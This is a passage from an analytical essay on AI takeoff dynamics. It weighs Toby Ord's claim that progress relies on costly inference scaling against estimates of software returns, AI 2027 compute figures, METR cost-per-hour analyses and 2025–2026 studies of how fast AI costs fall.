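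Allowing for this, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that r is between 0.5 and 2. They give about a 50% chance that better software alone would make progress accelerate.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that AI research by AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The 60% figure can be higher than 50% because progress can be very fast for a while even if it is slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, progress slows because r is 0.9, but the first doubling takes three days, so the first year still brings about five years of progress at today's rate.

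These probabilities depend partly on guesses. A critic on LessWrong objected that the model's formal presentation hides how little evidence supports its inputs, especially the estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson agreed that some of those estimates came from asking experts to guess and were "particularly untrustworthy", and added that r might already be below 1.

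### What expensive thinking does to this model

Eth and Davidson address the problem of compute-hungry inference, though they don't name Ord. They accept that the first AI able to automate research might have to think for thousands of seconds to do as much as a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. But an algorithm that gets the same answer with half the computation counts as a doubling of software and lets the same chips do twice as much research. Eth and Davidson therefore expect the shortage of compute to last for months or a few years.

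A thousandfold disadvantage takes about ten doublings to remove. At the rate Eth and Davidson estimate for recent software, one doubling every six months, that would take five years. They think a large AI workforce could cut the time per doubling to a month or two, which would shorten the total to 10 to 20 months. But the workforce would be small while each AI needs so much compute to think, so the first few doublings would probably take longer than a month or two each.

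High inference costs shrink the starting workforce without changing r. If r is above 1, progress still accelerates after a delay. If r is below 1, high costs have a more lasting effect, because progress can then be fast over a year only if it starts fast.

Human researchers could also make up for part of the shortage. Once AI can do 95% of the tasks in AI research cheaply, people can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would then receive up to 20 times as much human effort as now.

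### How many researchers AI 2027 could run

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which the fictional company OpenBrain automates its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that OpenBrain would use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers in the first quarter of 2027. That is enough for 300,000 copies, each producing 230 tokens a second, about 20 times the speed of human thought.

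The model in that quarter has about 10 trillion parameters. Dean expects distillation and better algorithms to cut this to 2 trillion by the end of the year, while the AI becomes far more capable. By then OpenBrain runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The forecast therefore depends on something like Gwern's argument being right.

Running AI researchers takes 6% of compute all year because a larger share would leave them too little compute for experiments. Experiments take 14% of the total in the first quarter and 35% in the last.

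Dean does not calculate what happens if research takes many more tokens than this, but the forecast provides the figures to do so:

| Tokens needed per unit of research | Share of compute for the same output | Output from a 6% share, in copies |
|---|---|---|
| As in the forecast | 6% | 300,000 |
| 10 times more | 60% | 30,000 |
| 100 times more | 600% | 3,000 |

If the same output took 10 times more tokens, OpenBrain could maintain it only by giving up most of its other work. Training, generating training data and experiments take 71% of its compute in early 2027. If the same output took 100 times more tokens, even using every chip OpenBrain had would not be enough.

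But 3,000 copies would still be a large research staff. At 20 times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 60,000 people, while Dean assumes OpenAI had about 1,000 employees in 2024. The 300,000 copies in the forecast make research only four times faster, largely because they have to share a limited number of experiments. Losing 99% of them would therefore slow progress by much less than 99%.

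Much also depends on whether the extra tokens have to be generated one after another. A piece of research takes no longer than before if 100 copies can each try a different idea, but a copy that has to write a chain of thought 100 times longer works at a fifth of human speed. OpenBrain could speed it up by spreading each copy over more chips, but by Dean's figures the limit is about 1,350 tokens a second. At that rate, each copy would work at roughly human speed, with only about 4,000 copies running.

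Smaller models and more chips alone would not overcome a hundredfold disadvantage within the year. In Dean's forecast, the AI researchers' combined output in tokens per second rises less than fourfold between the first and last quarters of 2027. OpenBrain would also have to make the AI get much more done with each token.

### The AI Futures Project's later forecast

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting models with a new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from the trend in time horizon and predicts when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. Its median date is about three to five years later than the earlier model's, mostly because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

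After coding is automated, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. For progress to keep accelerating during takeoff, AI's taste usually has to improve faster than ideas become harder to find. With one author's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. That author raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors outside the model, such as AI systems that help design and build hardware. Another author trusts the model's estimates of takeoff speed less than its estimates of when takeoff will begin.

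A reader asked the group about Ord's argument, giving the example of AI that can do all the coding in 2031 but is too expensive for anyone to use until 2035. One author replied that the model's definition of an automated coder includes efficiency, so the milestone would fall in 2035. Ord would count the four years of high prices as part of a slow takeoff, while the model would count them as time before takeoff starts. The author also thought that a large majority of the important recent gains had come from sources other than inference scaling, and would forecast slower progress if that turned out to be wrong.

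## October 2025 to December 2026: Measuring what AI work costs

If recent progress had come mostly from longer thinking, AI would be getting more expensive compared with the people who do the same work. In late 2025 Ord tried to measure this by estimating how much reinforcement learning achieves without longer answers, and by calculating what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. Both results suggested that costs were rising. Most of the larger datasets that followed in 2026 suggest that costs are falling, though the estimated rates vary widely.

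### The other half of the o1 chart

On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in thinking time raises it from 20% to 80%. Ord read the reinforcement learning slope as half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would then take four orders of magnitude more compute instead of two, hence the factor of 10,000.

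Those readings make the slope slightly more than half, which gives a figure nearer 4,000. But a later OpenAI chart fits Ord's number better. It shows accuracy on a version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold, first for o1 and then for o3. Ord also compared finished models. His estimate implies that ten times more reinforcement learning has about the same effect as three times more thinking, and o1 did need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar on two benchmarks, but Ord had to assume that GPT-5 had received ten times more reinforcement learning than o3.

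Even at this poor rate, reinforcement learning was at first a cheap way to improve models. On Ord's illustrative figures, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training by about 9%, for a gain that would otherwise have tripled the cost of every answer. This advantage ends once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, which Grok 4 appeared to have reached in July 2025, judging by xAI's launch chart. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning makes training as a whole 5.5 times more expensive. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord concluded that longer thinking was the only kind of compute scaling with much room left.

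Epoch AI doubted that anyone could conclude so much from so few points, partly because the slope depends on the training method. In one published comparison, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer reinforcement learning method as with a standard one, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. If OpenAI has made a similar improvement since o1, reinforcement learning would now be about as effective as longer thinking, and the factor of 10,000 would shrink to about 100. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings while reinforcement learning was a small part of its training costs. But Epoch AI agreed with Ord that the harder tasks that reinforcement learning makes possible usually take more tokens.

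### What an AI engineer costs per hour

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had become known for a chart showing exponential growth in the time horizons of leading models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the cost of the work was growing even faster. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's time horizon, divided by that horizon. If an agent uses $20 of computation on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes.

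Ord took the figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as its budget increases. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR lets models run until their results stop improving and often well beyond that. At first the horizon grows faster than the budget, so the hourly cost falls, but later the horizon grows more slowly than the budget and the hourly cost rises. Ord looked for the point where each model's hourly cost is lowest and the point where the model nears its limit, which he defined as the point where a 1% longer horizon requires 10% more money.

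| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 (its cheapest) | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (its cheapest) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (its cheapest) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

At its limit, o3 would therefore cost about $525 on a task an engineer could do for $180, and it would fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical use would fall further behind METR's headline trend over time.

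Ord acknowledged the chart's weaknesses. It covers few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1. The true costs of those models could be several times lower, and they are the ones that make the trend look steep. Some models don't give their answer until the budget has nearly run out, which distorts their curves. Ord told a reader that this subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

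### Longer tasks cost people more too

Inference bills can rise without AI becoming less affordable. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, pointed out that an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task when a person does it. If an AI moves from one-hour to eight-hour tasks and uses eight times as many tokens, its cost ratio (the cost of its inference divided by what a human would cost) stays the same. Developers can repeat that kind of progress indefinitely, but progress that comes from raising the cost ratio is limited because the AI eventually costs more than the person.

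Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 left the cost ratio low and roughly constant. The gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception, since they seem to have depended on spending much more on inference relative to human cost. The essay clarified what to measure, but its data were invented for illustration.

Ord replied that METR's curves support part of this account even more strongly than Greenblatt had supposed. On short tasks, some models' horizons grow as roughly the fifth power of the budget. But he also noticed that newer models are not always cheaper, since o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 with a small token budget. Greenblatt answered that METR had made the curves by cutting off agents partway through, so they reveal little about how well an agent would do if someone set it up to work within a small budget. Ord accepted this point.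 It also makes his hourly cost figures less reliable, because he took them from the same curves.

### A cost ratio of 3%

A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* later tested the idea on METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the commenter took the tasks it had completed that were close in length to its time horizon, then compared the cost of the tokens with the cost of a person doing the same work. For current leading models, the tokens typically cost about 3% as much as the person, and this ratio had not increased as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

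In the same analysis, the time horizon doubled about every three months whether spending on AI was unlimited or capped at 1/32 of the human cost, which is $3.75 an hour at Ord's rate for an engineer. Very little of the trend since 2024 therefore seems to depend on high spending.

Ord's figures are higher mostly because his method divides a budget large enough for tasks that take people four to sixteen hours by a horizon of only an hour or two. METR's chart counts a run as a failure if it is unfinished when the budget runs out. Once GPT-5's budget passed $10 a task, its horizon kept growing mainly because the model could now finish those longer tasks. When GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Across the models tested, Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, his upward trend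 is unreliable too.

The 3% figure also has a selection problem, because it counts only successful runs, and AI may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for it. Among successful runs, longer tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones, which probably reflects this selection. When the author included failed runs, the ratio rose for o1 and o3, which use many tokens even when they fail, but hardly changed for most other models. At the task length that models complete 80% of the time, AI also cost less than humans, and the ratio showed no upward trend. These checks support the finding about the trend more than the exact 3% figure, because a failed run doesn't show how much a success would have cost.

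If each attempt costs 3% of the human price and half of them fail, each success costs about 6%, provided someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Most of METR's tasks have automatic tests. In ordinary work, a person may have to check the result, and an hour of checking at $120 would cost far more than the AI. Ord suggested in another exchange that human checking, rather than the price of computation, might make long AI tasks uneconomic.

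### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

The cost ratio describes leading models when they are new. Other measurements track how the cost of a given ability falls after that. In Epoch AI's example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rough overall estimate was that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It warned that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, and that below some size they may be unable to act as capable agents.

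Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) at MIT found the same range using a larger set of prices. In *The Price of Progress*, they multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the prices charged between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on AIME-style problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, was also about 5-fold, but there was so little data that the cost may not have fallen at all.

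To find out how much of this came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with published weights. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computation. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms, which here include better training data and distillation.

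Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can be true because each new record takes so much more computation. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. That supports Ord, but the share was much smaller on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, and the result is a correlation across many models. Among only the seven models that had set GPQA records, adjusting for price did not change the rate of progress.

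Epoch AI published a more thorough estimate in September 2026. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In their most striking example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Prices fall 75-fold a year when an ability is new and 4.7-fold a year after two years.

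*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford study from the same months, found much slower price declines. Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, as statistical agencies do for other goods. Adjusted for quality, token prices only halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models each study counts. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, whereas Zhu follows the whole market, including models that are poor value. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same effect when they included every model with published weights instead of just the best-value ones. The yearly fall on GPQA Diamond shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold.

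The cheapest adequate model matters more for takeoff than the market average, since a developer running millions of copies will choose it. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing tests whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but shifted the yearly rate of price change by a factor of about 1.6.

### How long a hundredfold cost lasts

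Suppose the first AI that can do some important job costs 100 times too much for wide use. Dividing the logarithm of 100 by the logarithm of the yearly fall gives the number of years before the excess disappears:

| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Time to remove a hundredfold cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2-fold | 6.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
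| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Algorithms only, with research ten times faster | 59,000-fold | 5 months |

The average rates may be too slow here, because the job would be a new ability and new abilities get cheaper fastest. At Roodman and Bye's declining rates, a hundredfold cost would disappear in about a year and a half. But they suggest that prices drop quickly at first partly because a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up, and one of their readers added that investors are covering AI companies' losses. A smaller profit margin or a larger subsidy makes AI cheaper for customers but doesn't let the same chips run more copies. The threefold algorithmic rate is therefore the safer guide to the size of an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips, and it implies a delay of about four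 years.

AI research could shorten that delay. If AI made algorithms improve ten times faster, one year would bring ten threefold gains instead of one, and the hundredfold cost would last only five months. In takeoff models, speed-ups of that size come only once AI has automated most of the research. The effect in 2026 was much smaller. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Research also involves waiting for experiments, so overall progress probably sped up by less.

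### Chips and spending in late 2026

New chips can also offset greater use of inference. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. Even with no improvement in the models, that 4.6-fold annual growth would offset a hundredfold increase in inference per task in about three years.

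Developers' budgets are growing at a similar pace. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its third-quarter spending came to about $4.6 million an hour. If Anthropic spent all of it on AI engineers at o3's $350 an hour, it would get about 13,000 hours of engineering work every hour. At 3% of a human engineer's rate, or $3.60, it would get almost 1.3 million. In practice much of the money goes to training and serving customers, but the amount of engineering work it could buy depends heavily on the disputed cost ratio.

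Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, more than Karnofsky's several hundred million copies. Stewart's figure assumes that the agents run on cheap models, whereas Karnofsky had human-level systems in mind. Stewart also reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast, so developers evidently think the work is worth the computation.

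It is less clear whether supply can keep growing this fast. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. Long chains of thought need a lot of this memory because a chip has to store a record of the earlier tokens while it generates the next one. Expensive memory could therefore slow the fall in inference costs even if processors keep improving. The same collection shows that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow to keep building, and Epoch AI does not expect finance to be the immediate obstacle, but their spending can't grow faster than their income indefinitely.

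### Ord's forecast for 2027

In February 2026 Ord told readers that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as the rest of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. A large supply of new chips was also on its way. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising because of higher spending, so the slowdown might not show up in a benchmark that doesn't account for cost.

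Fast progress during 2026 is therefore not evidence against Ord. The cost ratio is a better test because it should rise if developers are relying on increasingly expensive thinking. It had not risen on METR's tasks. Ord's forecast also depends on reinforcement learning staying as inefficient as it looked on the o1 chart, the estimate Epoch AI trusted least. His case is stronger outside programming and mathematics, because almost all the cost measurements come from work that a computer can check. Costs could be rising for work in which success is hard to judge, but nobody has comparable figures for it.
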